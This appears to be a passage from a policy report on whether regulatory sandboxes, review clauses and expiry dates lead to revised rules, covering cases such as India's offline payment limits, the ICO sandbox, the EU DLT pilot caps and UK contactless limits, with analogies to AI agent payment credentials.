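Saal's *Regulatory Support for Financial Innovation* lists being "trapped in the box" among the risks of sandboxes, meaning that a firm finishes its test before the rule that would let it trade is ready. Kenya's capital markets regulator can authorize a firm to continue temporarily until new rules arrive. This solves the firm's problem but also removes some of the pressure to finish the rule.

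### India's offline payment limits

India's limits on offline payments, like the £50, £100 and £200 thresholds in the earlier example, cap what people can spend without an extra check. Indian rules generally require a second proof of identity for digital payments, often a code sent to the payer's phone, which can't arrive without a signal. In August 2020 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, invited payment firms to pilot small offline payments that didn't require the second proof. It capped each payment at ₹200, then just under $3, and total spending at ₹2,000 until the user topped up with the usual checks.

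Three pilots ran from September 2020 to June 2021 and handled about 241,000 payments worth some ₹11.6 million. The Reserve Bank announced a national framework in October 2021 and issued it on 3 January 2022, with the same two limits. In August 2023 it raised the limit per payment to ₹500. In December 2024 it raised the limits for UPI Lite, a wallet for small payments on the country's main instant payment network, to ₹1,000 per payment and ₹5,000 in total.

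This is an amended rule, and one of the few cases in which the regulator later changed the numerical limits as well. The Reserve Bank's formal sandbox deserves only part of the credit. Its first group of firms worked on retail payments, including offline payments, and six had finished testing by September 2021, shortly before the framework was announced. But the pilots were run separately and already included the limits, so the framework would probably have appeared without the sandbox.

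The pilots could show that offline payments worked, but not that ₹200 was the right limit per payment. All three used that limit, and the average payment was about ₹48, so they revealed little about what thieves would do if the limit were ₹500. When the Reserve Bank proposed the ₹500 limit, it cited demand for higher limits, and it kept the total limit of ₹2,000 to contain the risk. The later increases look more like cautious adjustments to a system already in use than the result of an experiment.

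### South Korea's exemptions

South Korea's Financial Services Commission has wider powers than the FCA. Under a special statute, the commission can designate an innovative service and exempt it from other financial laws for up to four years. It had designated more than a hundred services by the end of 2020, and the total later reached several hundred.

Designations are easier to count than changes in the law. The World Bank presents the Korean government's 2019 evaluation under the heading "regulatory outcomes", but it lists no changed rules, only 225 new jobs at 23 firms, investment of 120 billion won in 11 firms, and seven firms that had expanded abroad or were discussing it. The commission's next target was also a number of participants, over 100 firms by the end of 2020. A government could meet targets like these without amending any law.

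Some exemptions became permanent. In April 2019 the commission let Kookmin Bank sell mobile phone plans, which banks could not ordinarily do. Four years later, when the exemption was about to expire, the commission agreed to let banks sell phone plans as a regular sideline, and it completed the formalities in 2024. This counts as an amended rule because other banks could now enter the business too.

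The sandbox almost certainly mattered here, since the bank could not have built the business without the exemption. But by 2023 the business had hundreds of thousands of subscribers, and refusing would have been awkward whatever the trial had shown, because they would have had to be cut off or moved to another company. A long exemption can change the rules by making the old ones impractical to restore. The same could happen if a regulator let one payment company's agents spend without confirmation for four years and merchants rebuilt their checkouts around those agents.

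### Testing Britain's stablecoin rules before they were final

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, such as £1, and backs with a pool of safe assets. In 2025 the FCA published draft rules for issuers, and that November it invited firms to try them out in a special cohort of its sandbox. It chose four of the 20 applicants: Monee Financial Technologies, ReStabilise, Revolut and VVTX. According to the FCA, the firms tested under permissions they already held, so the purpose was to see how future rules would work rather than to exempt firms from current ones. The FCA told applicants to align their test plans with the draft rules, so all four firms tested much the same thing.

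The FCA announced on 25 February 2026 which firms would test stablecoins in its sandbox, according to MLex's *Monee, ReStabilise, Revolut, VVTX to test stablecoins in UK regulator sandbox* (2026). It published the final rules on 30 June. Even if testing began at once, the firms and the regulator had about four months to run the tests, discuss the results and redraft the rules. The rules take effect on 25 October 2027, according to AIMA's *FCA publishes final rules for the new UK cryptoasset regime* (2026).

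Britain had already decided to regulate stablecoins when the FCA named the firms, so the cohort could affect only how it did so. Parliament had passed the underlying regulations on 4 February, three weeks earlier. According to DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, the FCA had also consulted for three years through four discussion papers and ten consultation papers.

The FCA's *Stablecoin issuance* (2026) explains how the final rules differ from the draft and mentions the cohort when discussing three subjects. The table compares these subjects with two changes for which the FCA cites only the consultation.

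| Subject | Draft rule | Final rule | Does the FCA cite the cohort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to exchange a coin for money | By the end of the next business day after a full request, including identity checks | By the end of the next business day after the issuer receives the coin, with checks done first | Yes |
| Minimum share of the safest assets, for issuers that also hold a wider range | Based on forecasts of how much holders will redeem | Based on the worst day in the past 180 redemption days, with a 5% floor | Yes |
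| Public information about the backing assets | Update at least every three months | Same minimum, with clearer freedom over extra updates and format | Yes |
| Surplus in the pool | Remove it the same day | Up to 5% may stay | No |
| Assets held by a company in the issuer's own group | Not allowed | Up to 20% of the pool, with some exemptions | No |

The first change still gave issuers one business day, but started the clock after the checks against money laundering. A customer whose checks take a week could therefore wait much longer than one business day, although the FCA warns issuers not to put up unreasonable barriers. The same issue would arise with a rule that gave issuers of agent credentials ten minutes to revoke a stolen one. The rule would be much harder to meet if the ten minutes started when the baker reported the theft than if they started once the issuer had confirmed that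 the report was genuine. A firm that has to build the process is likely to notice this sooner than the person drafting the rule.

The second change concerns how much of its pool an issuer must keep in the assets that are easiest to sell. Under the draft, the issuer would forecast its largest daily redemptions over the next 14 days, add a margin based on its worst forecasting error in the past 180 days, and divide by the size of the pool. Suppose an issuer with a £100 million pool forecasts a peak of £4 million, and its worst past underestimate was £2 million. The draft multiplied such errors by 1.5, so the issuer would have to hold £4 million plus £3 million, or 7% of its pool, in these assets. That 7% would include the 5% of the pool that the draft required issuers to keep in bank deposits available on demand.

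The final rule doesn't require a forecast. If holders redeemed £6 million on the worst day of the past 180, the issuer must keep 6% in core assets. But the issuer must now hold the deposits in addition to that 6%. If they remain at 5%, the total is 11%, so the simpler rule is also stricter in this invented case. The issuer must also recalculate on every redemption day instead of every 14.

Sandbox firms had told the FCA that forecasts might be harder for small issuers. Respondents to the consultation made similar complaints, including that new firms would lack the data to forecast well. The redemption deadline also had opponents outside the sandbox, and 48% of the 52 responses on that subject opposed the draft. The FCA credits the consultation and the cohort together for these changes, and its explanations include no measurements from the tests, such as how long identity checks took. It is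 therefore impossible to tell whether the cohort changed the FCA's mind or confirmed what other firms had already told it.

Regulators made other changes through consultation alone. The FCA dropped its ban on custody within an issuer's group after 60% of responses opposed it, and modelled the 20% limit on an existing rule on client money. After the crypto industry objected, the Bank of England, which will share responsibility for the largest stablecoins, abandoned planned limits on how many coins a person could own, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Cancels Plans for Stablecoin Ownership Limits* (2026).

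The result is still an amended rule, or at least an amended draft, that every issuer will have to follow. Others had already decided to regulate, and the sandbox probably helped with the details.

### Sandboxes that changed little

Arizona opened the first state fintech sandbox in the United States in 2018. A firm could serve up to 10,000 customers for two years without the state licence it would otherwise need. Only about ten firms joined in the first two years, and no licensing rule clearly changed because of a test.

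The design made such a change unlikely. The state's attorney general ran the sandbox, but another agency issued financial licences, and a statute required firms to have them. Even after a very successful test, the legislature would have had to change that requirement. Firms proposed their own products, so legislators had no particular question to settle. The state also could not waive federal law, which covers much of consumer finance. After the two years, a firm could get an ordinary licence or stop.

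The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) did write many of the rules that its participants worried about. The World Bank presents the bureau's work with Upstart, an online lender, as a success. Upstart judged applicants partly on their education and employment, which raised the question of whether its model discriminated unlawfully. The CFPB gave the firm a "no-action letter", a statement about how it would treat the firm under fair lending law. In 2019 the bureau reported that Upstart's model approved 27% more borrowers than a traditional model would, at interest rates 16% lower.

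But the CFPB issued that letter in 2017, two years before it opened its sandbox, so it didn't need a sandbox to do so. The letter also didn't lead to a new rule for other lenders that use such models. On the five-part scale, it comes closest to a waiver for one firm. The arrangement ended after Upstart asked the CFPB in 2022 to terminate it, because the company wanted to add variables to its model without waiting for the bureau's review. Developers of AI agents, who may update their software every few weeks, would face the same problem with any approval tied to one version.

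Later that year the CFPB withdrew its sandbox and no-action letter policies after concluding that they were not achieving their aim of encouraging innovation that benefits consumers. Only a handful of firms had obtained approvals under the sandbox policy. Unlike Arizona's attorney general, the bureau could amend its rules, but it had set up the sandbox to reassure individual firms rather than to answer questions about the rules.

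Elsewhere, numbers are often low for the simpler reason that there are few firms to apply. The World Bank found sandboxes in countries with almost no fintech firms, where few applied and even fewer were admitted. UNSGSA and CCAF heard that around a quarter of regulators had launched sandboxes without first assessing demand, feasibility or likely results, and that some may have mainly wanted to look competitive. CGAP's *Running a Sandbox May Cost Over $1M, Survey Shows* suggests that sandboxes can also be expensive.

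### What do the productive cases have in common?

Regulators in India and the UK knew which rule was in question before testing began, and Malaysia's knew before testing ended. Malaysia's central bank had to decide whether identity checks must happen in person, and India's had to decide whether small payments could skip a second proof of identity. Arizona and the CFPB mostly waited for firms to bring products, and learned about those products. For this reason, CGAP recommends designing a sandbox around a particular regulatory barrier.

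The body running the test also had the power to change the rule. The FCA had that power over its redemption deadline, but not over consent to payments. Private organizations write most agent protocols, so a financial regulator could run an excellent test of how many mandates an agent may hold at once and still have no power to change the limit.

India and the UK also had a provisional rule ready. Firms could therefore object to specific details, such as when a time limit starts, and regulators could easily see where to add what they learned. Malaysia changed its rule without a provisional one, perhaps because it only had to remove the requirement for a visit.

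These features do not prove that sandboxes work. A regulator that has drafted a rule and invited firms to test it has usually already decided to adopt a rule of that kind, so new rules will follow such sandboxes even if the tests contribute nothing. This makes the sandbox's own effect hardest to isolate in the cases with the best results.

This matters less for technical parameters than for larger decisions. If a government has already decided to cap what agents can spend without confirmation, it still needs to know whether the cap should be £50 or £100, and per payment or per day. Sandboxes seem most useful for such details, which fits CGAP's view that they have become a vehicle for "incremental change".

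A regulator could make the effect of a test much easier to see by publishing beforehand how it will respond to the results. It might announce that it will raise the cap from £50 to £100 unless more than one payment in a thousand is mistaken. If only one in five thousand is mistaken during the trial and the cap stays at £50, the regulator will have to explain why.

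## Did data protection sandboxes lead to changed rules?

Malaysia's central bank could change its identity rule after a sandbox test because it had made the rule itself. Data protection authorities can rarely change the rules they enforce. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, binds organisations directly, and the national authorities that enforce it generally cannot suspend it. After leaving the EU, the UK kept its own version, the UK GDPR, which also takes legislation to change. An authority can choose not to fine a company during a test, but people whose data the company misuses can still sue, and a court may interpret the law differently from the authority.

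These sandboxes therefore usually produce interpretations of existing rules. The GDPR leaves plenty of room for interpretation. Its data minimisation principle, for example, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary", and the UK law defines none of those terms. On the scale used for fintech sandboxes, such an interpretation counts as guidance rather than an amended rule. It matters to other companies only if the authority publishes it and applies it to them too.

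### From exit reports to guidance in the UK

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened its sandbox in 2019, the first under the GDPR. According to the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox beta review* (2021), the ICO accepted ten of the 65 organisations that applied to the trial phase, and nine finished between June 2020 and March 2021. Applicants had to show that their product was innovative, would benefit the public and fell in a "grey area" of the law. The ICO offered them some assurance about enforcement. It also published an exit report on each project, which the FCA's sandbox procedure does not require.

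Some lessons reached the ICO's guidance because several participants had made the same mistake. They believed that encrypting or hashing personal data made it anonymous. The data isn't anonymous if the company keeps the key, or if someone could identify people by combining it with other records. The sandbox team reported the mistake to colleagues who were preparing guidance on anonymisation.

The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Insights Report 2024* covers 14 more projects and links several of them to later texts. The table lists these along with Jisc, a university technology body that took part in the trial phase.

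| Project | Later text | What changed, by the ICO's account |
|---|---|---|
| Jisc: using data on students' activity to support their wellbeing | Jisc's own code of practice | Universities gained advice for their sector and a template for assessing risks |
| Yoti: estimating children's ages | ICO guidance on biometric data | The ICO amended its definition of when such data counts as "special category" |
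| Thames Valley Police: combining public bodies' data on violence | Home Office guidance on the duty to prevent serious violence | The Home Office updated the passages on data protection |
| FlyingBinary: an online mental health service | ICO framework on children's best interests | The company's feedback influenced the design |
| Zamna and Smart Data Foundry: travel checks and financial research | ICO draft guidance on anonymisation | The projects informed the draft, and the ICO expected the final version to reflect them |

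Yoti's project is the clearest case. Special category data gets extra legal protection, and biometric data falls into the category when a company uses it to identify someone. Yoti's system estimates how old a face looks without trying to identify the person. The ICO amended its definition, which clarified the position for every company that handles biometric data, including those that never entered the sandbox. The law itself stayed the same. The ICO says only that Yoti's project "helped" and doesn't set out the old and new wording, so it is hard to tell how large the change was.

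The Thames Valley case shows that a lesson from a sandbox can also end up in a document that the data protection authority doesn't control. The local partnership was an early attempt to carry out a new legal duty, and the ICO worked with the Home Office on guidance for all the bodies subject to that duty.

After the trial phase, the ICO stopped admitting projects in groups and began taking them whenever they fitted its chosen themes and it had capacity. This is convenient for participants but makes projects harder to compare. CIPL, a data policy think tank, suggests in *Learning from Practice* (2025) that a sandbox meant to refine a particular regulatory position is more likely to use a narrow theme and a time-limited group, which allow structured comparison. One of the ICO's first participants wanted the main policy questions settled earlier. The ICO said it was working on that, which was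 sensible because in the more productive fintech sandboxes it was clear which rule was in question.

### When is a code number personal data?

Zamna's project is the closest to an agent registry. Zamna helps airlines check passengers' documents before the passengers reach the airport. It keeps cryptographic "signals" about earlier checks in its cloud, without passengers' names. When a passenger travels again, software at the airline turns the passport data into an identifier for retrieving the matching signals.

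Zamna could not name the passengers from its own records, so it was unclear whether the signals were personal data. The ICO concluded that they were, because the airlines held information that linked each signal to a person. This made the data pseudonymous rather than anonymous, so data protection law still applied.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu propose agent identifiers that work in a similar way. By the ICO's reasoning, such an identifier would be personal data for the registry if it led to an identifiable person, such as a baker who trades alone. It is less certain whether it would be personal data for the seller. In the Smart Data Foundry project, the ICO advised that information may be anonymous for one organisation and identifiable for another, so both have to assess it.

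### A shared database of risky customers

A customer whom one bank considers a money-laundering risk can apply to another bank that doesn't know about the concern. In December 2021 the ICO admitted into its sandbox a group of banks that wanted to share such information, with help from the Home Office and the trade association UK Finance. The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2024) describes the work, which ran from March 2022 to May 2023.

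An outside company would run a central database, and each bank would decide which of its customers to add. The ICO and the banks divided the process into four stages:

1. A bank enters a customer's details.
2. The database stores them alongside the other banks' entries.
3. Another bank, checking a new or existing customer, searches the database and learns whether there is a match.
4. That bank uses the result in its own investigation.

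The main legal question was who would be the "controller" at each stage, the party that decides why and how to use personal data and is responsible for it. The banks concluded that they would probably be joint controllers for the first three stages, because they had designed the scheme together for a common purpose, had jointly appointed the company that ran the database and would follow common rules. In the fourth stage, each bank would probably be a separate controller, because it would be making its own decision about its own customer. Joint controllers must agree on who does what, including who responds when customers ask to see their data.

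The banks also had to decide whether to share only the details needed to match a customer or to include the nature of the suspected risk. After informal advice from the ICO, they chose to share only the matching details, since a match was only meant to prompt the second bank to make its own enquiries. The ICO doesn't list the exact data fields, because a detailed public explanation could help criminals.

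The banks hoped to rely on "legitimate interests" as their legal basis. This requires a legitimate purpose, proof that the data is necessary for it, and a judgement that the customers' own interests don't outweigh it. The ICO thought the banks might be able to rely on this basis, but called its view high-level because it had not seen a detailed assessment of every activity.

The risks the banks identified included wrong matches, entries kept too long, and vulnerable people whom criminals had used without their knowledge. Under the agreed safeguards, no bank would act against a customer solely because of a match, and the banks would leave out anyone under 18.

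The original plan included a 12-week trial of the database, which the banks would judge against performance targets. The ICO and the banks later agreed to leave the trial out of the sandbox, and the banks were to run it on their own. The sandbox clarified who would be responsible for a wrongly listed customer, but without the trial it produced no figures on how often this would happen. Without those figures, the ICO could not have set a standard for how accurate a match needs to be.

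### A later law on the same subject

Besides data protection, the banks were worried about their duty of confidentiality to customers, which is outside the ICO's remit. Since January 2024, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 has lifted that duty, along with civil liability, for certain sharing of customer information to fight economic crime. The UK GDPR still applies, according to the government's *Guidance on the information sharing measures* (2025).

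The Act also protects a bank that shares information through a central database only if the bank has decided to restrict or refuse a customer's services or end the relationship because of concerns about economic crime, or can show that it would have done so had the customer stayed. In the sandbox design, each bank used its own judgement about whom to add.

Neither the exit report nor the government's guidance shows that the sandbox influenced the bill, although the Home Office was involved in the project and the new law covers the same subject. The bill was already before Parliament while the project was running, and JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' articles, mentions an industry pilot already under way at the time. The project and the law may have been separate responses to the same complaint from banks.

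The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since addressed the legal basis too. It makes preventing, detecting and investigating crime a "recognised" legitimate interest, a change due to take effect in 2026. An organisation that relies on a recognised interest must still show that it needs the data, but no longer has to weigh its purpose against the person's interests each time. This simplifies a test on which the ICO could offer only a cautious opinion. Again, no link to the sandbox has come to light.

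Permission has not led to much sharing so far. In March 2026 the Home Office said that, according to anecdotal feedback, direct sharing between firms was growing only gradually and sharing through intermediaries remained low. The law firm Macfarlanes, which reports this in *Data sharing under ECCTA*, points to a long habit of caution and the lack of any incentive to share. Companies that issue agent credentials might be just as slow to share theft reports, even if a regulator confirmed they were allowed to.

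### France, Norway and Singapore

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, chooses a theme for its sandbox each year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* describes a round on AI in public services and a later one on services for older people. For the later round, the CNIL selected six projects from more than fifteen applications. One of the six was a data-sharing system for home care.

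In the public services round, the CNIL worked with France Travail, the national employment agency, on a generative AI tool for jobseekers. Users of such a tool can type in anything, including details of an illness that the agency doesn't need. The CNIL recommended standard prompts that direct users to enter as little personal data as possible, and filters that block terms related to sensitive data. These recommendations explain how to apply the GDPR's data minimisation principle to a chatbot, but they didn't change the GDPR itself.

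Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR, and its data protection authority, Datatilsynet, admitted the first projects to its AI sandbox in 2021. One participant, the start-up Finterai, worked on the same problem as the British banks but used federated learning, in which each bank trains a model on its own customers' transactions and shares what the model has learned instead of the transactions. This avoids a central list of suspects, but someone might be able to work backwards from the model to the customers.

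Another Norwegian project raised a question that interpreting existing law could not settle. NAV, the welfare agency, wanted to predict which people on sick leave would need more help. Datatilsynet thought NAV had a legal basis for using such predictions to support its staff's decisions, but was unsure whether NAV could train the model on past claimants' data. Only legislators could remove that doubt, by giving NAV the clear power that a public body needs.

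Singapore is not bound by the GDPR, and its data protection law lets the regulator exempt organisations from particular provisions with a minister's approval. But its sandbox for privacy-enhancing technologies, opened in 2022, has mainly matched companies with suppliers, funded trials and given regulatory advice. Mastercard used it to test homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, for sharing financial crime intelligence across borders. In 2024 the regulator published a proposed guide to synthetic data, another privacy-enhancing technology. The guide recommends good practice and creates no new legal duties, and its subject alone does not show that a sandbox trial shaped it.

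### The ICO's case for a power to waive rules

The ICO has concluded that advice is sometimes not enough. In *Package of measures unveiled to drive economic growth* (2025), it proposed an experimental scheme modelled on those of Japan and South Korea, and said giving organisations full legal comfort would require new legislation. The ICO (2026) later described the aim as a "time-limited derogation" (a temporary exemption) from specific requirements, and obtained government funding to study it.

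The study, published in July 2026, found the scheme feasible. UKTN's *ICO explores new data protection sandbox* (2026) reports that the ICO considered the existing sandbox limited in two areas: cases that use real people's data and push the boundaries of data protection principles, and issues that require several regulators to balance different risks. Agent payments could fall into both areas.

The ICO expected significant benefits but few users. It estimated that about 36 organisations might take part through 2040 (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK data-law exemptions for AI could bring significant benefits, regulator says*). That is two or three a year, roughly the pace of the present sandbox, which has helped more than 25 organisations since 2019. A small scheme could still matter if one trial led to a better rule for everyone. Figueiredo reported that it was unclear in August whether the government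 would legislate. On 30 September a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions.

### What interpretation could settle for agents

The banks' four stages fit an agent log closely. Suppose several payment companies keep a shared record of agents' purchases. One company enters the bakery's order, the log stores it, and another company searches for it during a dispute, then decides whether to give a refund. If the companies designed the log together, they would probably be joint controllers of the entries and searches, while the company deciding on the refund would be solely responsible for that decision. The agent would not be responsible for any stage. As an ICO official told Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance".

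A data protection authority could also advise on what the log should contain. The choice between Options A and B would arise whenever an issuer cancelled a credential. Sellers need to know that the credential is no longer valid, but they may not need to know that the issuer suspects the baker of fraud. Even plain entries can reveal sensitive information. In a project on a shared list of gamblers, the ICO and the industry's trade body decided that names and contact details counted as health data, because being on the list implied a gambling problem. A log showing that someone's agent buys from a specialist pharmacy might need the same protection.

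An authority can sometimes even arrive at a specific number by interpreting a general rule. The GDPR forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary, and in 2021 the CNIL recommended a retention period of six months to a year, in most cases, for logs that record who used a computer system. An authority could recommend a similar range for agent logs.

A data protection authority could not set a common revocation time in the same way. Data protection law requires appropriate security, so the authority might tell one issuer that a full day is too long to leave a stolen credential active. But choosing between one minute and ten for every issuer means weighing theft losses against wrongful cancellations, and much of that concerns money rather than personal data. The authority also has no general power over how often sellers check for cancellations. A waiver wouldn't help, because no data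 protection rule sets the time. A payments regulator or the protocol's maintainers would have to set it. Before then, a data protection sandbox could establish whether issuers and sellers may pool their theft reports to find out how long revocation takes now.

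## Do review clauses and expiry dates get technical limits revised?

A revocation time for agent credentials may stay in force for years because nobody has to review it. Legislators can try to prevent this with a review clause, which sets a date for evaluating the rule, or a sunset clause, which sets a date for its expiry. The EU used both when it capped the size of a new kind of securities market.

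### Size caps for markets on a shared ledger

A distributed ledger is a record that several computers keep jointly. Some firms want to use one to trade shares and bonds and to settle the trades, which means exchanging the security for the money. EU law generally requires a central depository to record any security that trades on a public venue, so a firm that uses a ledger in place of the depository needs an exemption. In 2022 the EU adopted a pilot regime that lets national regulators grant such exemptions. It took effect on 23 March 2023.

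In return for the exemptions, legislators kept the markets small. The Council of the EU's *Market Integration and Supervision Package* (2026), a discussion paper for member states, lists the original limits:

- shares only in companies worth less than €500 million;
- bond issues of less than €1 billion;
- funds with assets of less than €500 million;
- no new securities on a platform if they would take its total above €6 billion;
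- a total of €9 billion, at which the operator must start carrying out its plan for leaving the pilot.

Licences could last no more than six years. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, had to report on the pilot every year and review it fully by 24 March 2026.

The first annual report was due in March 2024. ESMA (2024) said in a letter that it would not publish one, because no operator had a licence yet. The first operator, the Czech securities depository CSD Prague, got its licence that October, and two German firms, 21X and 360X, followed over the next seven months.

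ESMA (2025) delivered the full review in June 2025, nine months early. By the end of May, CSD Prague had recorded six share issues worth about €11.9 million in total and one debt issue worth €401, which together used about 0.2% of its €6 billion allowance. 21X had recorded one debt issue of up to $500 million, and 360X had not started trading.

### What could the review measure?

These figures show that the pilot was too small to test whether €6 billion was the right limit. No operator had come near it, so ESMA had no evidence of how a larger platform would perform. ESMA credited the caps with containing the risk of a failure spreading, which is plausible, but failures on platforms this small were unlikely to spread far anyway.

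The case for higher caps came mainly from firms that had not joined the pilot. Several potential applicants told regulators that the fixed limits were the main deterrent, and large institutions said the pilot was too small to justify the investment. Their statements are relevant evidence, but a firm loses nothing by saying it would join if the cap were higher.

Other obstacles, none of which a higher cap would remove, also kept the numbers down. 360X put its application on hold because it could not find a ledger-based settlement method that met the depository rule, and resumed only after it found a depository with a suitable system. None of the operators could settle trades in central bank money, the safest kind, and the ledgers had no live links to the traditional depositories.

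ESMA acknowledged that it had not carried out a formal impact assessment and that there was too little evidence to assess the pilot's risks and effectiveness. It nevertheless advised the European Commission to raise the caps and drop the six-year limit on licences, partly so that a larger pilot would produce better evidence.

ESMA also suggested replacing the single cap with limits that national regulators would tailor to each operator and change at intervals if the risks did not materialise. That comes close to a rolling rule. ESMA recognised that some thirty national regulators might treat similar firms differently, so it proposed EU-level guidance or approval. ESMA would be stricter with platforms that settle trades in privately issued money.

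### From €6 billion to €1.5 trillion

On 4 December 2025 the Commission proposed raising the €6 billion cap to €100 billion and the €9 billion trigger to €150 billion. Smaller platforms could choose lighter rules with limits of €10 billion and €15 billion. The Commission would also open the pilot to every type of financial instrument, end the automatic expiry of licences, and decide by 2030 whether to make the regime permanent. ESMA would publish interim reports less often, even though the pilot could grow much larger.

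Member states mostly supported higher caps, according to the Council paper, but at least two questioned what the caps measure. The market value of a platform's securities can rise because prices rise, even if nobody trades more. These governments suggested measuring trading volume or the sums awaiting settlement instead.

The Commission had put the proposal into a much larger package that would also move power from national supervisors to ESMA, which was far more contentious. In February 2026, operators and applicants wrote to the EU institutions to ask for faster action on the pilot (21X, *Digital Competitiveness and the MISP*, 2026). Adan, an association of digital asset firms, warned that the rest of the package could delay the new limits until around 2030. A six-year licence granted in October 2024 would expire in 2030. Hungary told the other governments in written comments that it sympathised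 with fast-tracking the pilot (Council of the EU, 2026), but the pilot stayed in the package.

Meanwhile, the firms' demands grew. In September, ten securities firms, including Nasdaq and most of the pilot's licensed operators, joined 16 fintech associations in asking legislators to remove the cap or raise it to €1.5 trillion, according to Ledger Insights' *DLT Pilot Regime*. They pointed to the United States, where a regulator's letter allows one organisation to issue digital versions of a far larger pool of securities.

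EU finance ministers agreed their position on the package on 9 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Savings and investments union* (2026). In December the European Parliament's economic committee voted 38 to 8 for a text that includes a €300 billion cap, as reported in Asset Servicing Times' *ECON votes to adopt MISP*. Parliament still has to negotiate the final law with the Council, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back tighter EU-wide market rules, eyeing securities supervision changes* (2026).

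The €6 billion cap is still in force, nearly four years after the pilot began and more than 17 months after ESMA recommended a change. The pilot has grown a little. ESMA's *Authorised DLT Market Infrastructures* (2026) listed six operators in January, and the Boerse Stuttgart exchange group received a licence in October, according to Asset Servicing Times' *Boerse Stuttgart Group receives DLT TSS licence*. But the trading record is little help in choosing between €100 billion, €300 billion and €1.5 trillion, and legislators are likely to settle the figure by bargaining.

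ESMA did the review that the clause required, and the Commission acted on it. But the original limits made the review less useful, because they kept out the firms whose activity would have tested those limits. A regulator could make the same mistake with agents. If it let agents spend only €20 a day in total, large companies might not bother to use them. A year later, the regulator would have data on small purchases, such as a bakery buying weather forecasts, and almost nothing on how agents handle a factory's supplies.

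### Ninety days between logins

The EU's open banking rules set a time limit that affected far more people. Suppose the bakery uses an accounting app that reads its bank account. Under a standard that applied from September 2019, the bank could let the app see the balance and recent transactions for up to 90 days without a fresh identity check. The baker then had to prove their identity to the bank again, typically with a password and a code sent to their phone. A baker with accounts at three banks had to do this with each bank.

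The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafted the standard, first proposed one month, then settled on 90 days after consulting the industry. The underlying law required the EBA to review its standards regularly but set no date.

App providers pressed for a change because they were losing customers who ignored or failed the check. The 90-day exemption was also optional, so some banks asked for a check more often than every 90 days, and some asked every time. In October 2021 the EBA proposed making the exemption compulsory for banks in most cases and lengthening the interval to 180 days. It finished its draft in April 2022, the Commission adopted it in August, and the new interval applied from 25 July 2023, 21 months after the proposal.

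The EBA based its case on the inconvenience to customers and the differences between banks. It had no trial comparing customers who logged in every 90 days with those who did so every 180, so it could not say how much fraud the longer interval would allow, or whether a year would have been nearly as safe. Doubling the interval was a compromise between the need for security and the wishes of app providers, many of whom wanted the bank's repeat checks removed altogether.

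The UK kept the same 90-day rule when it left the EU, but gave the FCA the power to amend it. The FCA proposed a change in January 2021, decided in November and brought the new rule into force in March 2022. The baker now proves their identity to the bank once. Every 90 days after that, the app asks the baker to confirm that it may still access the account, and it must stop collecting data if the baker doesn't.

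The interval stayed the same, but its purpose changed. Repeated identity checks guard against someone else using the connection, while asking for consent again guards against a connection the baker has forgotten. The FCA concluded that forgotten connections mattered more for an app that can read an account but not move money. If the law had ordered the FCA to review only the length of the interval, the FCA might also have chosen 180 days and left the rest of the arrangement unchanged.

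In June 2023, a month before the 180-day interval took effect, the Commission proposed another change that would move the EU closer to the British approach. The bank would check identity only at the start, and the app would check it afterwards. EU banks had to build systems for the 180-day rule while legislators were discussing its replacement.

An agent credential raises the same two risks. A regulator that separates them might let the agent's software renew its keys automatically every hour, and ask the baker to confirm the agent's authority only every few months.

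### Raising the contactless limit

The UK's limit on contactless card payments comes closer to a measured revision. Card companies introduced contactless payments in 2007 with a limit of £10, and raised it in steps to £30 by 2015. In April 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, they raised it to £45 within days so that people would touch keypads less often. They could act this quickly because the legal limit, which came from the same EU standard as the 90-day interval, was €50.

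Only the FCA could raise the limit further. It published a proposal in late January 2021 and raised the legal maximum to £100 about five weeks later, though shops needed until October to update their terminals. The FCA also raised the total that a customer can spend over consecutive payments before having to enter a PIN, from £130 to £300. This second limit matters more to the victim of a stolen card, because without it a thief could make one small payment after another.

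Banks already counted contactless fraud, so anyone could see how losses changed. Reported losses rose from about £19 million in 2021 to about £35 million in 2022, the first full year of the £100 limit, though they remained tiny compared with the total spent. The higher limit probably caused some of the increase, but people also went out and spent far more after lockdowns ended. No group of cards kept the old limit for comparison, so nobody can tell how much each cause contributed.

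The next change began in January 2025, when the FCA suggested dropping the fixed limit after the government had asked regulators for ideas to support economic growth. No review clause prompted it. Most consumers who answered the FCA's survey wanted to keep things as they were, but the FCA went ahead. Since March 2026, payment firms with low fraud rates have been able to choose their own limits. The FCA had years of low fraud figures to support the decision, but it also relied on a judgement that firms that must refund fraud victims will choose sensibly. Having to refund victims doesn't make firms account for the worry of customers who would rather have a lower limit, although many banks let customers set one.

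### How often do American agencies revise rules by design?

These European and British cases might be unusual. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for a general pattern in the United States, mostly in environmental, health and safety regulation. They collected 32 federal initiatives that reportedly involved programmed revision of existing rules, and asked which amounted to "planned adaptation". An initiative qualified if the agency had committed in advance to re-examining a rule and made a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the re-examination.

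Five of the 32 passed. They covered air pollution, aircraft safety, the safety of medicines already on sale, and nutritional standards for people and for animals.

McCray and colleagues ruled out more than half of the 32 cases because they could not confirm that a review had led to any substantive change in a rule, or had happened at all. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other agencies changed rules without studying their effects, or did the studies but left the rules as they were. The federal road safety agency produced a series of reports on how well its past rules had worked, but its staff could not name a rule that anyone had adjusted using the reports.

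Presidents of both parties also ordered agencies to re-examine their old rules, with little more success. The government published an account of the results only once, for a 90-day review under President George H. W. Bush in 1992. An economist who supported such reforms later found it hard to identify specific changes that came from that review.

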